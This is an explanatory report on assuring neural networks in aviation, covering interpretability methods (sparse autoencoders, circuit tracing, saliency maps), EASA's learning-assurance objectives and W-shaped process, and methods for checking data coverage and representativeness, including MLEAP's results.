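The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second penalises active entries, so that nearly all of *z* is zero for any one input. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. Because the autoencoder can use only a few entries at a time, it tends to give each recurring pattern its own entry. Researchers describe what the inputs that activate an entry most strongly have in common, then change the entry to see whether the network's output changes as expected from the description.

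The method does find real information. In a network that had learned chess from lists of moves, researchers used such entries to reconstruct the board position with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for an untrained network. Simple detectors, each trained directly for one property of the board, scored 0.98, but somebody had to choose those properties in advance.

A convincing description of an autoencoder's entry is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the network's own features. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Two common types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The best of all the types tested recovered 43%. On real language models, Korznikov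 and colleagues held part of the autoencoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. Descriptions predicted the activity of its entries with a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. However, a stricter test on one task did separate trained autoencoders from random ones.

An entry can also fail to activate on inputs that fit its description. One autoencoder had an entry for words beginning with S, and its strongest examples fitted that description well. But it did not activate on "short", because a separate entry for that word also encoded its first letter. A reviewer who looked only at the strongest examples for a red airport sign entry would miss any similar gap.

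### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not explain how a network gets from its input to its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this at the AI company Anthropic. They applied it to language models, which process text as tokens, meaning words or parts of words. Attention layers in these models move information between tokens, and ordinary layers of units process the information at each token. The method replaces the ordinary layers with something easier to read:

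1. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the ordinary layers compute. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the model with the transcoder in place of those layers. For an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.
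3. For one chosen prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The result now matches the original exactly, because the error terms supply whatever is missing.
4. They draw a graph from the prompt's tokens through the active features and error terms to the answer. The strength of an arrow is the activity of its source times the weight of the connection, so a feature with activity 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
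5. They remove weak nodes and arrows, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
6. They label the remaining features, then suppress or strengthen some of them in the original model to check whether the graph predicted the effect.

In one example, the model completes the acronym for an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N. The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, which combine to produce "DAG". Across many pairs of features, the influence the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing a feature, where 1 would mean both put the pairs in the same order.

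Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the explanation. When the researchers asked a model which year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, the graph showed that it answered "B" because a feature had marked B as correct. The graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention layers, which the graph leaves out.

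Shi and colleagues collect several figures for how much these methods explain:

| What the researchers counted | Model | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the outputs of one middle layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% |
| Influence along paths from prompt to answer that avoid every error term | 18-layer model | 61% |
| Prompts on which the researchers found the graph satisfying | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

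The shares measure different things, so they cannot be combined. The 18-layer model scores 80% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partly explained steps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) reported 61.7% on the strict score and 90.2% on the lenient one for the best of four transcoder designs. Its models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so comparing the two sets of scores does not measure progress. Even for the best design, more than a third of the influence on the strict score ran through error terms.

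An explanation that covers a large share may still leave out the part that matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that split a model's internal representation of a concept into two parts, the smaller of which held only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping the smaller part for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the much larger part was swapped.

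Another approach is to take apart the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, split about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 simple components, only a few of which should matter for any one input. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use, and this number stayed steady when the researchers allowed half, twice or four times as many components. That is encouraging, because the number of features in use in a transcoder grows with the size its designers choose. But the researchers also searched for counterexamples and found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output. A reviewer looking for unrequested functions would need to trust those judgements about which components are unimportant.

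Twenty-eight million weights is within the size range of the camera networks that Durand and colleagues discuss, so size alone may not rule out the method for aircraft. However, the evidence comes from language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a model that also accepts images, but human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph. An assurance process would have to show that two experts reach the same conclusion.

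### Attribution maps

Attribution maps are simpler and much more widely used. They mark the parts of an input that most affected one result, usually as a coloured overlay on an image. The basic version calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score for "sign" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If the highlighted areas lie on the grass behind a sign, the developers have reason to suspect that the network has learned to rely on the background.

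Slopes can be misleading even in a simple example. Suppose a detector's output is 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* is the strength of the yellow background and *b* the strength of the dark marks, both between 0 and 1. When both are 1, the output is 1, and a slight fall in either doesn't change it. Both slopes are therefore zero and the map marks neither feature, although the output would drop to 0 if both disappeared. Other methods use larger changes or modified slopes to avoid this, and their maps often look cleaner.

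A clean saliency map may have little to do with what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should change completely. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even after the later layers were random. They mostly traced the edges in the picture, which is why they looked plausible to people.

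Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it identifies the right cause. Each map also covers only one input, and it shows which parts of that input the network was sensitive to, but not what the network computed from them. For example, a map can be centred on a sign even when the network has mistaken it for another kind of sign.

### What EASA means by development explainability

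EASA's guidance for machine learning, whose Issue 02 appeared in 2024, separates explanations for people who use a system in operation, such as pilots, from those for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. The second group includes development explainability, which EASA places with learning assurance under the heading of AI assurance.

Under the guidance, a developer should identify who besides the users needs explanations, and what each needs to support development and learning assurance. The developer must then document the methods that meet those needs, either for the whole model or for individual outputs. A data engineer might need to know which conditions cause most of the errors, while an investigator needs recordings to reconstruct what the system did.

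EASA lets the developer choose the method and, realistically, does not ask for a full account of what every weight does, since no method could supply one. A developer could therefore meet the objective with attribution maps that reveal very little, unless the authority asks how the developer checked them.

### Could interpretability support assurance?

Engineers may eventually be able to check a network's parts as they check the parts of other machines. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a method meant to make this possible. The method collects the examples that most activate each part of a network and passes them to a second model, such as CLIP, which represents images and words in a common form. An engineer can then search the network for a concept such as "grass", find the parts that respond to it and see how much they contribute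 to a decision.

This method could reveal that a sign detector depends on grass before any test includes a sign on concrete. It could not yet replace a review, because the second model is itself a neural network, and the team would have to qualify it as a tool before relying on its output in place of a required check.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology because a model's mechanisms, like an organism's, arise without anyone programming them. Biologists know a great deal that is useful without having a complete list of an organism's parts, but reviewers of source code have such a list for a program and need it to rule out functions that nobody asked for.

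The main reason to doubt that interpretability is enough for an assurance case is that ruling out harmful mechanisms is harder than finding one. Finding one takes a single good explanation, but showing that there are none means accounting for everything that could matter, including the rare features that current methods recover worst. Better tools may shrink the unexplained part, but theoretical results show that some hidden behaviour can, under cryptographic assumptions, go undetected even by someone with full access to the weights.

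Interpretability is more useful for deciding what to test. If an autoencoder or a map suggests that a network relies on grass, the team can photograph signs on concrete and measure how the network performs on them. That measurement is valid evidence even if the explanation that prompted the test was wrong.

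## What is learning assurance, and what steps does it consist of?

The score from a test with photographs of signs on concrete is unreliable if someone labelled the photographs carelessly or if the team also used them in training. Learning assurance therefore covers the work that leads up to a measurement as well as the measurement itself.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) gives the standard definition of learning assurance. It consists of all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a team has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The part of the system that contains the network must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust enough.

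The first half of this definition follows that of development assurance, except that the team looks for errors in the learning process rather than in requirements, design and implementation. Examples include mislabelled images, a kind of weather missing from the data, or a test image included in the training set by mistake. "Planned" means that the team decides beforehand how it will look for these errors. A team that arrives at a good network by trial and error and writes the documents afterwards does not meet the definition.

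The second half is largely new. A network will sometimes be wrong, so the team must state how often by specifying a level of performance. Generalisation and robustness are included because a network can meet every requirement on the team's own images and still fail at another runway. All of this applies to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, which is the network and the ordinary software that prepares its input and processes its output. A filter that discards an occasional bad frame can therefore help meet a requirement. "Adequate" and "sufficient" have no fixed values, and EASA expects the developer to propose acceptable levels for each use.

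### How EASA arrived at the definition

The main steps come from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops autopilot software. The project ran from July 2019 to March 2020, and EASA called the resulting report a first major step in defining learning assurance. The report adapted aviation's usual development process to machine learning and examined what theoretical guarantees can be given about a network's performance on new data. It mostly left out the computers used to train and run the network.

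A second project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, filled that gap. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2021) discusses how to move a network onto aircraft hardware without losing the performance measured earlier. It also covers explainability and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in flight. It corrects one point in the first report, whose wording could suggest that developers may consult the test set while still choosing between models.

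EASA (2021) used findings from both projects in a draft of its first guidance, released in April 2021. The final version, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, followed in December. It covered only Level 1 systems, which inform or advise a person who makes every decision and takes every action. According to Aviation Today (2021), the draft described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that training on sampled data would generalise to data met in operation. Issue 02 replaces this with "an adequate level of confidence", which is closer to what a developer can deliver, and adds that models should be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

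Issue 02 also extended the guidance to Level 2, where the system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. It added the first objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses training data without labels.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules. It also covers Level 3, where a person may supervise from a distance or not be present. Learning assurance does not fit symbolic systems, because they have a knowledge base instead of training data. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal's opening chapters, reports that EASA therefore adds a parallel form of assurance for knowledge-based AI. The essay also reports that EASA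 calls the operational design domain (ODD) a "proxy" for traceability. A team can show that an output arose within the conditions it had declared, instead of linking the output to a requirement. The steps below follow Issue 02, because EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 as a proposal in a paper for a regional meeting in September.

### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side goes down from the requirements for the aircraft, through those for each system, to the code. The right side goes back up as the team tests each level against the requirements at the same level on the left. A neural network needs a second descent and climb, which turn the V into a W. The team first goes down from the requirements through the data to training, then up as it tests the trained model. It goes down again as it converts the model to run on the aircraft, and up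 as it tests the converted model. In practice, the team often goes back a step, for instance when training reveals that data are missing.

CoDANN's running example was Daedalean's Visual Landing System, for small private aircraft. A camera on the nose is its only external sensor. One network finds the runways in view. After the pilot selects one, a second network works out the runway's geometry from a cropped image, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position and its deviation from the intended glide path. The system works only in daylight, in good visibility and with hard-surface runways. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) applied the W-shaped process to the system in a project with the FAA. Their practical reason for the system is that 41% of accidents with small non-commercial aeroplanes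 happen during landing.

Issue 02 uses the same system as a worked example. It sets 46 numbered objectives for the steps of the W, in four series: DA for planning and requirements, DM for data management, LM for learning management and IMP for implementation.

| Step | Objectives | Record it leaves | Type of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | Plan for learning assurance, requirements, ODD, reviews of both | Ordinary, with additions for data and the ODD |
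| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | The three data sets, with the origin of each item, its labels, changes and checks | Learning |
| Learning management | LM-01 to LM-04 | Design of the network, training settings, results the team will accept | Learning |
| Training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Training curves, validation scores, results of repeated training | Learning |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-08 to LM-15 | Test scores, stability and robustness results, final description of the model | Learning |
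| Conversion to the inference model | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Every change to the model and its effect; the usual software and hardware documents | Learning for the conversion, ordinary for code and hardware |
| Verification of the inference model | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | A second set of test results, compared with the first | Learning |
| Final check | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirmation that the data and tests cover the requirements and the ODD | Learning |
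| Verification of requirements | DA-10 | Test results from the complete system | Ordinary |

Two further objectives, CM-01 and QA-01, apply configuration management and quality assurance throughout. Daedalean, for example, stored a checksum for every file, from the original images to the trained models, so that nobody could alter one unnoticed.

### Requirements and data

The team first writes a plan for meeting each objective. It then sets requirements for the constituent, including the conditions in which the constituent must work. EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the constituent. For the landing system, the operational domain covers altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds the brightness and contrast of the camera image. A range in the ODD can be narrower than the corresponding range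 in the operational domain if the network performs too poorly at the edges. Occasionally it is wider, because examples from just outside the permitted range can improve performance inside it.

Some requirements emerge only later. For example, training may show that the network needs a minimum brightness. This is a derived requirement, meaning it may not trace to any higher-level requirement. DA-08 requires the team to report it to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who might otherwise not know that the guidance will switch off at dusk.

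DA-04 requires the data themselves to meet requirements on where they come from, how accurate the labels must be and how independent the three sets must be. In the landing project, people marked the four corners of the runway in every image. Several people worked independently on the labels and their validation, and the team inspected samples of the labels under ISO 2859-1, a standard for checking batches of goods. The team also recorded every change it made to an image, such as a colour correction, so that it could reproduce the result.

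Dividing the images into training, validation and test sets takes care, because successive frames of one landing look almost the same. If a team distributed frames at random, the test set would contain near copies of training images, and a network that had memorised those would score well. Daedalean took account of runways and landings when it split the data, so that the network was also evaluated on runways it had not seen in training. A separate group created the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase. These precautions help keep the test independent of training, but they do not show whether the images cover enough of the conditions the aircraft will meet.

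The example starts without complete written requirements for the constituent and its data because the projects had a limited scope. EASA says these requirements would be a central part of a real assessment.

### Training and testing

Before training, the team records the network's design, the training algorithm, the method for setting the starting weights and the results it expects. Recording the expected results first makes it harder to lower the pass mark later to whatever the network achieves. Under LM-04, the team should also provide a bound on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development.

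LM-03 requires the team to say how far it relies on the training software and computers, and to qualify them accordingly. Daedalean used TensorFlow, a free software library, on a cluster of graphics processors. Qualifying this software and hardware to aviation standards would be a huge task, so the company relied on them as little as possible and planned to verify the finished inference model instead. This avoids much of the difficulty that Luettig and colleagues found with tools for machine learning, but only if the later tests can expose any errors the tools introduced.

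After training, the team files the training curves and the validation scores. Under LM-07, it must also show that the process is reproducible. Daedalean trained the network several times on different selections of the data to check that the models scored about equally well. If leaving out a small part of the data had changed the scores greatly, it would have shown that the network's success depended on a few images.

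The team then evaluates the trained model on the test set. If the model fails, the team may correct the data or the settings and train again, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set and require a new one. Dmitriev and colleagues improved their sign detector after studying its failures on the test images, so under this guidance they would probably have needed new images for the final score.

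This step requires more than good average performance. The team checks the trained model against each requirement that it can test at the model level (LM-10), under small disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12), and in adverse conditions (LM-13). For LM-13, EASA suggests testing with snow and fog where the ODD includes them, inputs unlike the development data, and adversarial inputs. The landing project blurred patches of the image to see how the output changed, and calculated how an error in the network's estimate would affect the aircraft's calculated position. EASA's worked example cites both analyses under stability and robustness. These analyses help find the disturbances that matter most, but LM-12 tests should cover the whole ODD, and the example does not describe any that do.

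### Conversion for the aircraft

A trained model contains parts that only training needs, and the onboard computer often cannot use its format. Conversion removes those parts and turns the weights into constants. The team may then change the arithmetic to suit the hardware. It has to identify each change and confirm that the outputs stay within a tolerance it set beforehand. With a tolerance of one pixel, if the trained model placed a runway corner at 212.4, an inference model that places it at 212.9 passes, and one that places it at 214 fails. Changes that alter the model's behaviour, such as pruning (deleting weights that contribute little), belong in the training steps under LM-06, so that the tests of the trained model cover them.

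Under IMP-05, the writing of the code returns to ordinary development assurance. DO-178C suits this task because programmers can treat the trained model as their low-level requirements, as Dmitriev and colleagues did. Hardware can be harder to assure. EASA notes that existing guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, such as the complicated interference between tasks running at the same time.

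The team then repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model. For IMP-11, it tests the constituent on the target computer, and again inside its subsystem with real sensors connected. Daedalean did not reach this stage. Its system flew in Florida in March 2021 on uncertified commercial hardware because time was short. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. However, the flights do not show that a team can preserve a network's measured performance on certified equipment, so the second half of the W remains largely a plan in this example.

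EASA calls the final check "verification of verification". Reviewers confirm that the team chose the right ODD, that the data met the requirements set for them and that a test covers each requirement. They also check that the performance tests covered every pair of ODD parameters. The landing system has eight main parameters. If the team divides each into four ranges, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, too many to photograph. But the eight parameters form only 28 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 448 in total, and each image covers 28 of these combinations. Tests that cover all 448 can still miss a combination of three conditions, such as early morning, rain and a great distance from the runway.

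EASA presents this step as helping to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, which is the purpose of structural coverage in ordinary software. The step achieves this only partly. For example, if a network locates a runway partly by the hangar beside it, tests across weather and distance may never reveal the problem, because hangars are not a parameter of the ODD.

### Bought, reused and retrained models

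Many developers start from a network someone else trained. Under RU-01 they must first assess whether its task, ODD, performance and documentation match the new use. They must also analyse what the model can do (RU-02) and prepare to deactivate any function they do not need (RU-03).

A team that buys a finished model does no training, so it only has to assemble a test set. It can rely on the supplier's documents for several training objectives, including the generalisation bounds. If the documents are insufficient, the team has to meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the supplier's data. Functions are also hard to deactivate. The team can ignore a detector's "helicopter" output, but the weights behind that output also contribute to the others.

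Retraining a bought or older model on new data, known as transfer learning, saves little of the paperwork. The early layers may keep their weights, because edges and colours matter in most image tasks, but nearly all the objectives apply again. For models that an authority has already approved, the amount of repeated work depends on what changes:

| Change to an approved model | What the team repeats |
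|---|---|
| Use at another airport | Collection and checking of data for the new conditions, training and testing, implementation |
| New task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Practically the whole process |
| New version of the training software | Learning and implementation, with the existing data |
| New onboard computer | Implementation, with any new requirements it brings |

The final checks apply in every case. These rules prevent a developer from carrying an old approval over to a new use, but they also mean that a team that wants to improve its network every month would have to repeat most of the W each time.

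### Does following the process make a network safe?

A team can complete every step and still not know how often its network will fail in service. Many objectives require the team to describe, document or capture something. For example, LM-05 requires a record of the training result, whether or not the result is good. The landing system could contribute to failures classed as hazardous, one grade below catastrophic, and safety engineers need to know the probability of such failures. LM-04 comes closest to providing that probability, but EASA concedes that the theoretical bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data.

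Critics have long said the same of DO-178C, and Rushby's conundrum about correctness and failure rates also applies here. But DO-178C has a long safety record, which learning assurance lacks.

One response is to specify what the finished product must be like and let the developer choose how to demonstrate it. The Overarching Properties, which a group from industry and government began to develop in the mid-2010s with the FAA's support, take this approach. Michael Holloway of NASA has written the main explanation of them. There are three:

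- **Intent:** the written definition of the product's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

In the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software met an unsafe specification, the fault lay in intent and not in correctness.

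With these properties, the developer of a landing system would not have to trace weights to requirements just to satisfy a rule. Test results would count directly towards correctness. Intent would still be difficult to show without a way to define a runway in pixels, and innocuity would be even harder, because the developer would have to know what the network does beyond its task. The developer can see which evidence is missing more clearly from the Overarching Properties than from a list of activities, but still has to find that evidence.

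In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York introduced a different approach called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The six stages of AMLAS cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. These resemble the steps of the W, but at each stage the developer must also state a claim and explain why the evidence supports it.

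For the landing system, one claim might be that the network locates the runway's corners accurately enough on any approach within the ODD. The test results would support this claim, and a further claim would have to argue that the test images represent such approaches and that nobody used them in training. A reviewer can challenge each step in this argument separately, whereas a completed checklist might show only that the test took place.

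Safety cases can also become a mere formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A fixed list of objectives leaves less room for that assumption, and an authority needs less expertise to check whether a product meets the list than to judge a new argument for every product.

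Defenders of process evidence reply that product evidence depends on it, and this is true of neural networks. Suppose a network must be 96% accurate, and a team has fifty networks that would each achieve 95% in the long run. On a test set of 1,000 images, chance typically shifts a score by about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best of the fifty will score about 96.5%. The team has measured that score correctly and the network appears to pass, but only a record of how the team chose it would reveal that the score overstates its long-run accuracy.

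Conversely, perfect records cannot make up for a network failing its tests. EASA's process includes both kinds of evidence, because LM-09 and IMP-08 require the developer to measure performance and pass the results to the safety assessment. A developer could use the same records as evidence in an AMLAS safety case, and would then have to explain what each one contributes.

Balduzzi and colleagues give the W-shaped process a more specific justification. Learning theory provides a bound on how far performance on new data can fall below performance in development, provided that the data are a fair sample of what the system will meet. The process is meant to ensure that the data meet this condition. This is a clearer link to performance than anyone has established for MC/DC, but it depends on the sample being fair. If the test images come mostly from clear mornings at Swiss airfields, they are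 not evidence about how the system will perform on a hazy evening in Florida, even with careful records and a well-written argument.

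## How can a data set be shown to be good enough?

Labelled examples take the place of a network's low-level requirements, so reviewers can check them in a similar way. Each label should be correct, and the data set should not omit cases such as night landings. Reviewers also need to check the share of each kind of image. It affects the network, because training favours whatever is common, and the test score, because the score is an average over the test images.

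### Data quality requirements

EASA uses ED-76A, an existing standard for aeronautical data such as navigation databases, as the starting point for the data requirements that developers must write. The table lists the main data qualities, with invented examples for a landing system.

| Quality | What the developer has to show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data cover the whole ODD in enough detail | At least 50 images for each pairing of weather and time of day |
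| Representativeness | The data are an independent sample with the proportions expected in operation | The share of hazy approaches matches a year of weather records |
| Label accuracy | The marked answers are right within a stated tolerance | Corners within two pixels in 99.9% of images |
| Traceability | A reviewer can follow each item back to its source through every change | A record of flight, camera, time and every colour correction |
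| Integrity | Storage and transfer have not corrupted the data | Each file still matches its original checksum |
| Timeliness | The data fit the period of use | No images from before the runway's last repainting |
| Independence of the test set | The test set shares nothing with the training and validation sets | Each landing contributes images to one set only |

EASA may relax the last requirement for low-criticality uses and accept a small overlap between the data sets. For safety-related uses, it expects the test set to share no items with the other sets.

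EASA also lists ways for errors to enter the data, such as using one camera in development and another in operation, or taking everything from a single source. Cleaning the data can also do harm, because someone who deletes overexposed pictures as faulty may be deleting the only examples of a low sun. With good traceability, a reviewer can find the deletion and ask about it.

Completeness and representativeness pull in different directions. Suppose 2% of landings take place in snow, and a network misses 1% of runways in clear weather and 20% in snow. A representative test set of 1,000 images contains about 20 snowy ones, and the network fails on about four of them. That is too few to measure its performance in snow. A set that is half snow measures it well, but the overall error is then 10.5%, far above what passengers would experience. The team can weight the two results by how often each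 condition occurs:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%

This works only if the 2% figure is correct, and it has to come from weather and traffic records because it cannot be determined from the images.

### Counting cells

EASA describes one way to check completeness, which is to divide the range of each ODD parameter into bins and count the examples in each combination of bins, or cell. The landing system has eight parameters, so five bins for each would give 5⁸ = 390,625 cells. Ten images per cell would require about 3.9 million images, many of them in conditions that a test pilot might wait years to meet.

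Covering only every pair of values, as in EASA's final check, takes far fewer images. Five bins per parameter give 700 pairs. Each image covers 28 of them, so at least 25 images are needed in theory, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

However, 25 images can fill at most 25 of the 390,625 cells and cover at most 1,400 of the 7,000 combinations of three values, so they can miss failures that require three conditions together. Suppose a network fails when a low sun ahead of the aircraft reflects off a wet runway. The test set might include a low sun ahead over a dry runway, a low sun behind the aircraft over a wet runway, and a high sun ahead over a wet runway. Every pair of the three conditions is then present, but no image shows the glare.

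Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried counting all the cells for a real task. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, used VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the height difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice. With 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, they produce 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced this number in two steps:

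1. They gave the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed one bin each, which left 192,000 cells.
2. They removed cells where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, or could not get close enough to conflict in the time left. At its maximum vertical speed, the system's own aircraft changes height by about 53 feet per second. Ten seconds before the closest approach, it can come within 100 feet of the other aircraft's height only if the difference is now at most 633 feet. This left 76,416 cells.

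They then found that the nearly two million states recorded in their existing simulations filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its completeness. The method also lists the empty cells, which the team can turn into new scenarios.

The second reduction is safer than the first because it follows from physics if the other aircraft flies level. The first depends on the other aircraft flying level in all the researchers' scenarios, although the ODD allows it to climb or descend. Filling all 76,416 cells would therefore provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. Stefani and colleagues also stress that one example is enough to count a cell as covered, so coverage shows that the team tested there but doesn't show whether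 the network gave the right advice.

### Comparing the data with operation

To check that a data set is representative, a team has to compare it with the conditions expected in service. Standard statistical tests can do this for a single parameter, such as time of day, altitude or average brightness.

Suppose airport records show that 30% of landings take place in the morning, 50% around midday and 20% in the evening. A representative set of 200 images would have about 60, 100 and 40 in these groups, but the team has 45, 125 and 30. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

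(45 − 60)²/60 + (125 − 100)²/100 + (30 − 40)²/40 = 12.5

A random sample of landings would give a value this high only about once in 500 tries, so the team should conclude that its images over-represent midday. For a continuous quantity such as altitude, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Each curve shows what share of the data lies below each value.

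A team can easily misread a pass. With only 40 images in the same proportions (9, 25 and 6), the result is 2.5. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large 29% of the time, so the smaller set passes although it is just as skewed. These tests also assume independent samples, but 200 frames from four landings are closer to four independent samples than to 200. EASA advises choosing the test and its requirements in advance, because a team that tries several tests afterwards will probably find one that its data pass.

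EASA considers that comparing a data set with the records on parameters such as time, altitude and brightness may be too shallow a test for images. The data set can match on all of these even if every runway in it has a hangar on the left. Nobody can list all possible backgrounds as parameters and test each one.

The first CoDANN report proposed a more general check called a distribution discriminator, a function *D* that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. *D* can be any method, including another neural network, as long as it returns a high probability for data sets known to come from the intended distribution and a low one for data sets known to come from elsewhere. Testing this doesn't require labelled images, so it takes fairly little effort.

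To test *D*, the team needs some data that it already trusts to be representative. If all the trusted images come from Swiss airfields, *D* may correctly reject images from Florida, but it cannot show that the aircraft will fly in Florida. The team must also choose the unsuitable data sets for the second test, and *D* may miss any kind of difference that none of them contains.

### What MLEAP found

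EASA commissioned a larger study, the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which ran for two years with EU funding. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which announced the project's final report, describes the project's aim as finding concrete ways to comply with the learning assurance objectives. The partners were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, which makes software for checking neural networks.

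The project worked on three uses. One system transcribes air traffic controllers' radio instructions, another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and the third, ACAS Xu, keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports what happened when the partners applied data-checking methods to them:

| Method | Result | Weakness |
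|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab, a tool that looks for wrong labels | Three alarms in the damage photographs, all of them false | The network had trained on the photographs it was checking |
| Principal component analysis, which reduces each picture to a point on a flat plot | Dents filled their region fairly evenly; lightning damage left large gaps | The plot could not show whether the gaps were missing data or pictures that would never occur |
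| Search for rare combinations of speaker characteristics | Few recordings of women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents | Many speakers' roles were missing from the records |
| Neuron coverage | Suggested that the lightning data sets represented each other well | The test set had three pictures |

The lightning data consisted of 28 training pictures, six validation pictures and three test pictures. A network can get only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of three pictures entirely right, so the test set was too small to check the project's 95% accuracy target. Counting the pictures was enough to show this, without any of the specialised tools.

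The partners also tried a risk-based method, in which people divide the data into categories by level of danger and check that each is well represented. For ACAS Xu, they classed any distance above 2,000 feet between two aircraft as "safe", although two airliners flying towards each other at 1,000 feet per second each would close that distance in one second. Of the 94 million samples, 94.87% fell into the "safe" category. The partners attributed this imbalance to their categories, not the data, because people without expertise in collision avoidance had drawn up the categories for the demonstration. They kept the categories unchanged, since adjusting them to fit the data would have defeated the purpose of the check.

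Even a correct count needs interpretation. In one speech data set, women's voices made up 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, compared with about 20% in the consortium's reference figures, so the consortium judged the data unrepresentative. But a speech system has to recognise every controller's speech, and the extra recordings probably help it recognise women's. Whether the surplus is a fault depends on whether the team uses the data to train the system or to estimate its average error.

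The MLEAP project reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in the executive summary of *MLEAP* that no method they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and that all the methods remain "fuzzy" and require rigorous expert analysis. They recommend combining several methods. In its guidance, EASA likewise expects case-by-case assessment with extensive expert judgement, and it still presented MLEAP as part of its approach in September 2026.

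As a first step, the consortium suggests that developers document which factors they considered, which methods they chose and why, so that experts can judge whether the work is sound. Others could then challenge their judgement, but two panels of experts could still reach different conclusions about the same data.

### Wrong labels

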